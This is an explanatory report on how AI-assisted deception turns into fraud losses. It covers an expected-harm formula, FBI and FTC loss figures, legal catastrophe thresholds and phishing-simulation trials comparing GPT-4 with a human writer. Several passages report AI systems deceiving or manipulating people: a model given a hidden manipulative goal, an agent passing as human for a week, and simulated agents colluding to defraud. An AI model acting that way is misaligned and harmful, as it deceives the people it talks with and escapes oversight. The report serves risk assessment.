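# How much deceptive skill does an AI need to cause serious harm?

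## How a deception turns into a loss

Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, information or access. Confidence tricksters did it in person and by post long before the internet, and criminals now do it by email, text message, phone and chat. Lately they have started using large language models, AI systems that write fluent text on request. These can write a fake invoice, keep up a flirtation or draft a phone script.

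The damage depends on how well the AI deceives, how many people the criminals approach, whom they choose, and how much money each success brings in. A system that fools only one person in ten thousand will still find ten thousand victims if somebody aims it at a hundred million people. This report covers any deception of people for gain or access, whether a person directs the AI or the AI runs unattended. It excludes political persuasion and AI that misleads its own developers.

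### The main kinds of scam

Phishing is the most familiar example. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, defines it as unsolicited emails, texts and phone calls that purport to come from a legitimate company and ask for personal details, financial details or passwords. The lure is the message, call or story meant to get the target to take the first step. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of phishing text written by language models, divides a typical lure into a false story (your account is suspended), an instruction (verify it), a reason to hurry (you have 30 minutes) and something to click. Spear phishing is phishing written for one named person or a small group.

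In business email compromise, the attacker poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, or takes over that person's real account, and redirects a payment. House purchases are a common setting, because the buyer already expects an email with bank details for the deposit and the attacker can send one with false details.

Romance-baiting takes much longer, because the scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and divides the work into three stages: Hook (mass messages to strangers), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking the money).

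In a voice scam, someone phones the victim and claims to be a bank employee, an official or a relative. In the "distress" version, the victim hears what sounds like a family member in trouble.

Language models help with different kinds of fraud in somewhat different ways, partly by improving the deception and partly by making labour cheaper. The FBI describes official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, fake profiles and scripts for romance scams, and investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. According to Gressel and colleagues, some scam compounds have built translation tools on language models so that workers can write to people whose language they don't speak. In a voice scam, a language model can generate the words while a separate system clones the voice.

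### From attempt to loss

An attempt has to get through seven steps before anyone loses money. In a phishing campaign against a bank's customers, the message first has to arrive, and spam filters and dead addresses stop many messages before a person sees them. Wording has some influence because filters check the text, but so does the sender's technical set-up. Then the recipient has to notice the message among the others in the inbox. A good subject line helps, and so does lucky timing.

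Next the recipient has to believe the story long enough to act on it, and then take a first action, such as clicking a link, replying or staying on the phone. Deceptive skill matters most at these two steps. It means how likely a given attempt is to make a given person believe something false and act on it, with the number and choice of targets held fixed. Even a perfect lure fails with some people who believe it, because they are busy or have no account at the bank it mentions.

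Follow-up is everything between the first action and the payment. It may be thirty seconds of typing a password into a fake page or two months of daily chat. Skill matters here too, but it is a different kind from writing a good opening line, and scam companies divide the work accordingly. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff sent the opening messages and built trust. Once a victim trusted them, they had to hand the victim to senior staff, who handled the money.

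The victim must then send the money, which is possible only if they have it and the bank allows the payment. If the criminals have stolen a password instead, they must get into the account and make the payment themselves.

The last step is cash-out, which means turning the transfer into money the criminals can keep. Stolen payments usually travel through other accounts first. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a public notice, names banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong as frequent intermediate stops and reports a growing number of payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and payment processors. Persuading the victim does not help the criminals complete this step. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI learned of these cases while there was still money to freeze, so the share frozen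 across all fraud is surely much lower.

Two cases in the FBI report show that a fraud can fail even after the victim has sent the money. In March 2025 an elderly homebuyer in Missouri received false instructions, which appeared to come from a title company, to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. The account's owner was also a scam victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government office in Oregon fell for a similar fraud and sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment and the sending bank recalled it. The criminals had completely deceived the city's staff but lost the $6 million because they had reused an account.

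Researchers divide this process in different ways. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where a scam conversation is heading, has three phases: initial contact, engagement and termination. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier and ends later, with six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, falsifying identities and documents, engaging the victim, evading detection, and scaling up to reach more people. Only falsification and engagement directly affect what the victim believes. An AI could therefore help a criminal a good deal, for instance by researching targets, without being any better at deceiving them.

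### Expected harm

The chain leads to a simple formula:

Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. (Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same form for cyberattacks.) P is itself a product, with one factor for each step:

P = p(delivery) × p(notice) × p(belief) × p(first action) × p(follow-up) × p(transfer) × p(cash-out)

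Each factor is a conditional probability. The factor for first action, for example, is the chance that someone acts once they have received, noticed and believed the message. Every step has to succeed, so if any factor is zero, the product is zero.

Here is an invented campaign of 100,000 messages:

| Step | Chance of getting through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50% | 50,000 |
| Notice | 40% | 20,000 |
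| Belief | 10% | 2,000 |
| First action | 50% | 1,000 |
| Follow-up | 20% | 200 |
| Transfer | 50% | 100 |
| Cash-out | 80% | 80 |

At $500 each, the 80 losses come to $40,000. Suppose the criminals get a better writer, human or machine, and 20% of those who notice the message believe it instead of 10%. If nothing else changes, every later number doubles, and the campaign takes $80,000 from 160 people. But doubling any factor in the formula doubles the total loss, so the criminals could have had the same result by keeping the old writer and sending 200,000 messages to similar people.

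That equality depends on the other factors staying constant, and often they won't. Suppose the better lure brings in 1,000 extra clicks, but from warier people, only 2% of whom continue past the fake bank page. That adds 20 people at follow-up, 10 transfers and 8 losses. Doubling the skill then raises the takings from $40,000 to $44,000, while doubling the volume would still raise them to $80,000. But if the extra messages trigger a spam filter, doubling the volume adds little, and doubling the skill can add more. And if the criminals have only enough bank accounts to cash out 80 payments a month, neither doubling raises the takings.

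Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so a lure that already fools 60% of readers can never become twice as effective, whereas the number of messages has no such limit.

P is also an average over everyone the criminals approach. If they stop writing to people who bank elsewhere, P rises even though the lure hasn't changed. The definition of deceptive skill therefore holds the choice of targets fixed.

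AI's uplift is the harm done with AI minus the harm the same criminals would have done without it. AI may raise any of the three factors, and the increases multiply together. For example, with 50% more attempts and a 20% higher chance of success, harm rises by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

### Clicks and conversions

Phishing tests often report a click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. In the invented campaign, 50,000 people receive the message and 1,000 click, so the click rate is 2%. The conversion rate is the share of attempts that end in a loss for the target. Here it is 80 in 100,000, or 0.08%, so using the click rate in its place would overstate it by a factor of 25.

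In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured part of this gap in real attacks between October 2018 and September 2019, well before criminals had today's language models. Many phishing pages loaded images and scripts from the website of the company they imitated, so one large financial firm could see when people visited such pages. Of the visitors it recognised as its own customers, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account, on average about five days after the visit. Oest and colleagues cite earlier research that put the click rate for mass phishing at 5 to 8%. Multiplying these rates gives roughly four to six frauds per thousand messages received, but I wouldn't rely on that figure because the rates come from different campaigns.

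The 7.42% is also a minimum, because the researchers could see fraud at only one company, and that company was protecting the accounts of the visitors it spotted.

Some scams have been measured along the whole chain from attempt to loss. *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) tracked fake cryptocurrency giveaways, in which a supposed celebrity or company promises to send back double whatever the viewer pays in. One in 1,000 scam tweets produced a victim, as did 4 in 100,000 views of scam livestreams. Conversion rates depend on what counts as an attempt, and these two aren't directly comparable because a single tweet may reach thousands of people, while a view is roughly one person. Despite the low rates, the scammers took nearly $4.62 million from hundreds of victims, or at least several thousand dollars each on average. The cryptocurrency payments were irreversible, so no bank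 could recall them as the one in Oregon did.

### Deceptive skill and its neighbours

Three other abilities or tendencies are easy to confuse with deceptive skill: general persuasiveness, hacking skill and willingness to deceive.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing the person's reasoning, and deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A model's ability to persuade people with sound arguments is weak evidence that it could impersonate someone's bank, and a fake invoice can be convincing without containing any argument.

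Hacking can stand in for deception. The FBI's definition of business email compromise covers accounts compromised through either social engineering or computer intrusion. An attacker who has broken into a supplier's real mailbox can send false bank details from the right address, in the middle of a real conversation, and needs very little deceptive skill after that. When either route is enough, the probabilities no longer simply multiply. If phishing gets the attacker in with probability a, and a software flaw does so independently with probability b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Better phishing therefore adds little for a strong hacker. If b is 90%, doubling a from 10% to 20% raises the total only from 91% to 92%.

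A model's willingness to deceive is different from its skill, which is how well its deception works. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to pursue a hidden goal; others only read information cards. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict their success. The stakes were much lower than in a fraud, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that refuses to deceive would be bad at it.

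Willingness means whether the model complies when a criminal directs it and, when an AI runs unattended, also which tactics it adopts without being asked. Researchers have tested parts of the unattended case. Gressel and colleagues had an AI agent keep up a week of friendly chat with 22 participants who thought they were talking to a person. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated groups of AI agents that coordinated in private and carried a fraud from first contact through trust-building to a request for payment, although the victims were also AI agents. Outside the laboratory, an unattended system would have to complete the same seven steps as a human criminal, including getting an account that can receive the money.

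## What counts as serious harm, and what fraud costs now

N × P × h gives a sum of money. Whether that sum is serious harm depends on who loses it and over what period. "Serious harm" could mean the ruin of one victim, a large yearly total from many smaller losses, or a single event that costs more than some fixed amount. An AI would need a different level of deceptive skill for each.

### Ruin, totals and catastrophes

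A fraud ruins someone when it takes money they can't replace. In 2025 the FBI stopped a woman from selling her house to put $500,000 into a fake investment, and a man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings. That year 12,444 people aged 60 or over told the FBI they had lost more than $100,000 each.

Taking that much from one person usually requires a lasting deception, because the victim has to keep believing it while they sell assets or borrow. Scammers are often good at this. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. Of the 3,780 victims it reached in 2025, 78% did not yet know they were being scammed. But the scammers only had to convince these particular people, and may have failed with nearly everyone else they wrote to.

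A large yearly total requires no minimum level of skill, since enough attempts can make up for a very low chance of success.

Causing a $1 billion loss through a single deception is much harder. The victim must have that much money and be able to move it, so it is generally an organisation with staff who check large payments. The loss would be more than 160 times the $6 million that the city office in Oregon sent to criminals. Thefts of this size do happen. The FBI blamed North Korea for taking $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, though it called the theft a hack.

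### What the law counts as catastrophic

Two American state laws set thresholds for harm from a single event. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act sets the same thresholds.

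The Californian definition also covers only certain conduct by the model. The model must have given expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in one of two ways. The first is carrying out a cyberattack, and the second is doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes theft by false pretences, so an AI that defrauded people without such oversight could in principle fall under the law.

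Most AI-assisted fraud would not meet the legal definition. If AI raised the losses reported to the FBI by 10%, or about $2 billion a year, that would mean roughly 100,000 more complaints at the average loss per complaint. The harm would be twice the legal threshold, but thousands of unconnected criminals would have caused it in separate incidents, and most of them would have directed the AI themselves. A lawyer might argue that one automated campaign is one incident, however many victims it has, but that argument wouldn't cover a general rise in fraud.

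There is a reasonable case for writing the law this way. Investigators can trace a single incident to a model, and a developer can plan for it, but it is hard to tell which model contributed to a national total. European rules are looser. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk without requiring one catastrophic event. They think this could cover many smaller attacks that together do great damage. But a flood of fake delivery texts might not count as sophisticated.

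### What Americans report losing

People reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI in 2025, in 1,008,597 complaints. That is $1 billion every 17 or 18 days. The total includes hacking and other online crime, but fraud accounts for $17.7 billion (85%).

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
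| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

In 2015 the figure was only about $1 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so almost all the growth through 2022 came before criminals had easy access to a capable language model. Losses grew by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. In dollars, the average annual increase hardly changed, going from about $3 billion to $3.5 billion. AI may still have added to losses, because growth might have slowed further without it. But anyone who attributes the whole rise since 2022 to AI has to explain why losses were already rising so fast before then.

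The rise came mostly from larger losses. Complaints were 27% higher in 2025 than in 2020, when there were 791,790, while the average loss per complaint nearly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. This means that h in the formula grew much faster than the number of reported cases. Fraud losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, have also risen, by nearly 430% since 2020. An FTC official attributed this mainly to a sharp increase in the number of people who lose $100,000 or more, according to testimony quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026).

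Average losses differ greatly between crimes, as the FBI's figures for 2025 show:

| Crime type | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint | Complaints that add up to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | 8,400 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 8,100 |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | 22,400 |
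| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | 24,900 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 | 890,000 |

Phishing looks almost harmless here, partly because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a phishing email leads to a diverted company payment, the loss may appear under business email compromise. Many people also report phishing messages that cost them nothing.

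The changes in fraud losses since 2023 are hard to explain by better writing alone. Business email compromise depends on convincing messages, yet its losses fell from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $2.77 billion in 2024, then rose to $3.05 billion in 2025. Investment fraud losses rose from $4.57 billion to $8.65 billion over the same two years. Phishing complaints fell by 36%, while the associated losses rose more than elevenfold.

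The FTC keeps a separate count of all kinds of fraud, online or not. People reported losing about $16 billion in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. Adding the two totals could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

### Why complaints undercount and surveys can overcount

Most victims never report the crime to the authorities. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre said that it heard from only 10 to 12% of American cybercrime victims in 2016, and Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at about 14% (both cited by Lukosiute and colleagues).

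Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that losses worldwide are $631 billion a year. They take the FBI's 2024 total of $16.6 billion, multiply it by 10 to account for missing reports, and multiply again by 3.8 because the world economy is that many times larger than the American one. If victims reported 90% of cases instead of 10%, the same calculation would give $70 billion. It also assumes that the average unreported loss is as large as the average reported one, and it is probably smaller.

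A survey avoids this problem by asking a random sample of people, whether or not they filed a complaint. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) reports that about 15 million American adults, or 6%, were victims of financial scams that year. That is about 15 times the number of complaints the FBI received, but the estimated $68 billion in losses is only a little over three times the FBI's total. Gallup's victims lost about $4,500 each on average, compared with $20,699 per FBI complaint. The two sources don't cover quite the same crimes, and the FBI also counts businesses, but the gap suggests that people with large losses are much more likely to report them. If so, multiplying reported losses by 10 would exaggerate the total.

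Official and campaigning bodies have nevertheless published much higher figures. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that the FTC's upper estimate for 2024, including unreported losses, was $195.9 billion. That is roughly 15 times what people reported to the agency. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total, in figures reposted in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

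Surveys have their own weakness, because a few answers can decide the result. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults, according to a companion article (Gallup, 2026). Six per cent of that is about 310 victims, and the $68 billion estimate rests on what they said they lost. With about 267 million adults in the country, each respondent represents about 52,000 people. Without adjustment for extreme answers, one person who wrongly claimed to have lost $100,000 would add more than $5 billion to the national total.

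Errors of this kind don't cancel out, because someone who lost nothing can mistakenly report a loss, but nobody can report a loss below zero. Since 94% of people in the sample were not victims, a few false reports among them could outweigh many small mistakes by real victims. Some people also report their initial loss without subtracting what their bank later refunded. A survey can also underestimate losses if it misses the rare person who lost several million dollars.

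The surveys also suggest that attempts rarely succeed. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 58% of American adults said they get messages, calls or advertisements every day that they suspect are scams. If each of them gets just one a day, that is about 57 billion a year, or roughly 3,800 attempts for every victim in Gallup's survey. The real ratio is probably higher, since many people get several a day, though some of what they suspect must be innocent. Either way, fraud does not need a high average success rate to reach its present total.

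### GovAI's estimate of worldwide damage

Estimates of worldwide cybercrime damage range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) gives a much-quoted prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. That is around a tenth of the world's annual output, which is hard to believe.

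Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own, which is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their figure adds up the money that criminals take, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence. It leaves out indirect costs such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

Individuals' direct losses come to about $200 billion. The source is an academic survey of roughly 10,000 American adults in 2020, which asked about six crimes, including bank and card fraud, goods that never arrived, and extortion. For each crime, Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the share of people affected by the average loss, which gives about $49 per adult per year. Then they adjust for inflation, for crimes outside the survey, for the number of American adults and for the size of the world economy:

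$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The 0.30 is the six surveyed crimes' share of cybercrime against individuals. Lukosiute and colleagues' table gives this share as 14% for 2024, but the calculation beneath it uses 30%. Dividing by 0.14 instead would raise this component to $444 billion and the grand total to about $740 billion. That is still inside their interval, but the estimate depends heavily on this uncertain share. The survey also has the weakness described above, since 78% of the $49 comes from the 1% of respondents who lost money to bank or card fraud.

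Businesses and institutions account for another $200 billion or so. In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That works out at $726 per business across the whole sample. The remaining factors turn the worst incident into a year's total, one business into all British businesses with employees, the private sector into the whole economy, and Britain into the world:

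$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues round this up. They say the factor of 3 is a judgement. The average affected business reported about 20 attacks a year, so the factor could be anything from 1, if only the worst attack cost money, to 20, if every attack cost as much as the worst.

Spending on defence adds about $100 billion. Market research firms estimate yearly cybersecurity spending at $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint and count half of it, assuming the other half pays for responding to incidents and is already in the business figure.

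The Global Anti-Scam Alliance gives a larger worldwide figure for scams alone. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, cites it as more than $442 billion stolen in 2024–25. GovAI's method gives a very similar figure, $444 billion, with the 14% share, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

### How much AI would have to add

With a baseline, one can work out how large a proportional increase would add a given sum:

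| Baseline per year | Adds $1 billion | Adds $10 billion | Adds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (low end of GovAI's interval) | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $200 billion (individuals' direct losses only) | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| $500 billion (GovAI's central estimate) | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion (high end) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The state laws use $1 billion, and some AI companies have used $100 billion or more in their safety policies. For deception, the row for individuals is probably a better guide than the central estimate of $500 billion, because that estimate includes hacking and defence spending that more persuasive scams wouldn't directly increase.

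These are small changes in skill, provided every attacker benefits. The invented campaign in the previous section produced 80 losses from 100,000 messages, so a 20% increase would mean 96. If AI helped only the attackers who account for a tenth of what is stolen, they would have to steal three times as much to produce the same 20% rise overall.

*Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reasoning could justify banning ordinary improvements to software. With a baseline above $1 trillion, anything that made attackers 1% more productive would do $10 billion of damage, and ordinary improvements might have that effect. The objection works against a rule that forbids any product that adds $1 billion to a worldwide total, but the extra losses are just as real to victims whatever the baseline. A fair judgement would also count the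 product's benefits, including the frauds it prevents. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that AI also strengthens defenders and leave open whether its net effect is harmful, though they expect large companies and rich countries to gain more protection than small businesses and poorer countries.

Nobody could detect an increase of $1 billion in the statistics, because losses reported to the FBI rose by $4.3 billion in 2025 and GovAI's interval is $900 billion wide. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore recommend watching for indirect signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people scam operations employ.

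### What an "AI-related" label shows

In 2025 the FBI began to report how many complaints mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. These included $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud and $30 million of the $3.0 billion lost to business email compromise. The breakdown by crime type adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so the AI-related losses for particular crimes may be somewhat too low.

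The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" could get the label even if the scammers wrote every message by hand. A victim who chatted with a language model for two months and took it for a person would have no reason to mention AI. The FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. News coverage has sometimes treated the label as proof that scammers used AI. For example, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

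Even a perfect record of which crimes involved AI would not measure AI's uplift. Suppose a scammer who stole $100,000 a year with his own scripts starts using a chatbot and still steals $100,000. All of his takings now involve AI, but the uplift is zero. Suppose instead that the chatbot saves him enough time to scam a second person, whom he approaches without it. That second loss is entirely due to AI, but the record would miss it because he didn't use AI on that victim.

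The average labelled complaint involves about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of that gap comes from the large share of investment fraud among labelled complaints, so it doesn't by itself show that AI makes fraud more profitable. Labelled complaints involve more money than the overall average for investment fraud ($145,000 against $118,500) but less for romance fraud ($30,000 against $40,000).

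The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025. That is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by seven, the factor the federation applies to all losses to correct for unreported crime. The correction makes the estimate less certain, because it adds uncertainty about how many victims don't report the crime to the existing uncertainty about what the AI label means.

### Harm other than money

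Of the 3,780 people whom Operation Level Up warned in 2025, the FBI referred 38, or 1%, to specialists for suicide intervention. Those warned had just learned that their savings were gone or in danger, so they may not be typical of fraud victims. If the same share applied to the 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud that year, around 600 people would have needed such help, though a referral does not mean that someone died. The state laws' other threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Like the financial threshold, it applies to a single incident, so suicides that follow separate frauds would not be added together.

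Milder distress is very common. In Gallup's survey, 73% of adults whose household had experienced a scam said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing.

Dollar totals leave out almost all the harm from some crimes. In sextortion, the criminal obtains sexual images, often by posing as someone of the victim's own age, and then threatens to publish them. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025. The 11,316 victims under 20 lost about $1.3 million in total, or $115 each, which is hardly any harm under the formula.

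The people who send the messages may be victims too. According to UN estimates that Lukosiute and colleagues cite, criminals may be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. People who escaped have described extreme violence and punishment for missed quotas. If AI does the work more cheaply than coerced workers, criminals may traffic fewer people, but if it makes each worker more productive, they may want more workers.

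## How much the quality of a lure matters

Lure quality is how likely a message is to get a recipient to take the first step, with the recipients and the number of messages held constant. It is the part of deceptive skill that matters before any follow-up.

A lure combines a topic, a supposed sender, wording, layout and timing. Language models have mostly helped criminals with the wording, so how much they add depends on how much of a lure's quality comes from its wording.

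### Ten lures at UC San Diego Health

Most of the evidence comes from phishing simulations, in which an organisation sends its own staff imitation phishing emails and records who clicks the link. Clicking is harmless and usually leads to a page that explains the test and gives some advice. Security companies sell software for running these simulations, along with ready-made emails. Simulations are useful to researchers because staff receive the emails at work, among their real ones, without knowing which are tests.

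In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of phishing simulations run between January and October 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The data cover 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses, and finance and IT staff. Each month every employee received one of ten emails, all from the library of the security company Proofpoint. The medical centre randomly assigned employees to four groups, each with its own order of emails, so the groups often got different lures in the same month.

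| Supposed sender and story | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| IT security: your Outlook account is suspended, reset it | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| IT support: hackers have your password, reset it | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Human resources: enrolment for benefits is about to open | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Unknown person: a shared document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| Unknown doctor: a medical file to review quickly | 18,438 | 9.2% |
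| Financial-sounding sender: a DocuSign document to review | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| Human resources: new evacuation plan, please sign | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic authority: pay your speeding fine | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Human resources: new dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Human resources: new vacation and sick-leave policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

The best lure drew 17 times as many clicks as the worst, from largely the same workforce. In the median simulation, about 10% of recipients clicked. The Outlook and dress code emails each went to only about a quarter of the staff, in a single month, so timing may explain a little of the spread, but it can hardly explain a 17-fold difference.

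Fewer than 10% of employees had clicked by the end of the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eight months. About 26% clicked at least twice, and one person clicked every time. The average click rate was just under 13% per email. If every employee had been equally likely to click, roughly two-thirds would have clicked at least once. The real figure is not far below that, so most of the staff were vulnerable to some of the emails, not just a small gullible minority.

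The trial's main purpose was to test training. The medical centre randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice about that email, as either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, the control, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. Across all the lures, the trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Staff who had recently done their compulsory yearly security course did no better than those who had done it long before.

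One reason is that most people didn't read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Training changed the click rate by less than two points, while the choice of email changed it by 29. Two of the researchers said "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" in their conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025).

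### Skill or choice of topic

The two most successful emails were simple notices from human resources. The DocuSign email imitated a real service's messages and came from a domain that sounded like a financial institution, yet it drew less than a third as many clicks as the vacation policy notice. Even lures on similar themes had very different click rates, with 7.6% for benefits enrolment and 30.8% for vacation policy, though both concern what staff get from their employer.

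Nobody asked the staff why they clicked, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Vacation and sick leave matter to nearly everyone, human resources departments do send such notices, and reading a policy seems harmless. But a warning about a stolen password is the standard example of a phishing email, and the staff had probably seen many of them.

Choosing a good topic is a deceptive skill, but it is easy to copy. Once somebody has found that emails about vacation policy work, the next attacker can use them without understanding why. An attacker can also find a good topic by trial and error. Sending the Outlook email to 500 people and the vacation email to another 500 would produce about 9 and 154 clicks respectively, a difference large enough to show which works better. An attacker who sends enough emails can therefore make up for poor judgement about topics, as long as they can see who clicks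 and the early failures don't alert everyone.

A trial in Germany separated the effects of a lure's features more carefully. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, sent 12 emails to 7,044 accounts at a university hospital in January 2024. They varied ten features in different combinations, which let them estimate the effect of each. The features included the apparent sender (inside or outside the hospital), urgent language, a greeting by name, a threat of losing access or a promise of a better system, the day and hour of sending, and whether the email concerned Outlook or payroll.

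Click rates for the phishing emails ranged from 21.3% to 43.8%. No single feature raised the share of staff who used the fake login page by more than 6.7 percentage points. Urgency, authority, mentions of payroll and sending just before the weekend helped, while alarming words such as "ACHTUNG" had no clear effect. The difference between the weakest and strongest emails came from the combined effect of small advantages.

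That spread is a factor of two, compared with 17 in San Diego. The German emails were all competent variations on two related stories about system updates, whereas the San Diego emails covered a wide range of stories. Together the trials suggest that polishing a reasonable lure may double its success rate, and that replacing a bad story with a good one can increase it far more.

### AI against human writers

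To isolate the effect of the writer, researchers have to keep the topic and the sender the same. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, a test on 9,129 employees of a large American university. They gave the same three requests to a communications professional and to GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023. They then lightly edited the professional's emails so both versions had the same sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. Each employee received one of the six emails.

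| Supposed sender and story | Clicked, human / GPT-4 | Entered data, human / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: fill in a professional development form | 21.7% / 21.3% | 10.6% / 11.1% |
| University office: reserve glasses for the solar eclipse | 6.7% / 10.3% | 2.5% / 4.2% |
| Unknown colleague: a remote job offer | 4.5% / 4.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |

GPT-4's eclipse email clearly did better than the professional's, but the differences in clicks for the other two emails could be due to chance. Overall, 12.2% clicked on GPT-4's emails and 10.9% on the professional's. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but its t-value of 1.84 is just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

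The choice of writer changed the click rate by a factor of 1.6 at most. Changing the story and sender together changed it by a factor of 4.6, from under 5% for the job offer to over 21% for the supervisor's request. A questionnaire supports this finding, though only 34 of the 463 people who had entered data answered it. They rated the internal email address 4.77 out of 5 as a reason for trusting the message, and urgency 3.43. Good writing doesn't help an attacker break into an employee's account, which is usually necessary to send from such an address.

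The trial had only one human writer, and each writer produced one email per topic. The eclipse result may therefore reflect those two particular emails, and a different professional might have won.

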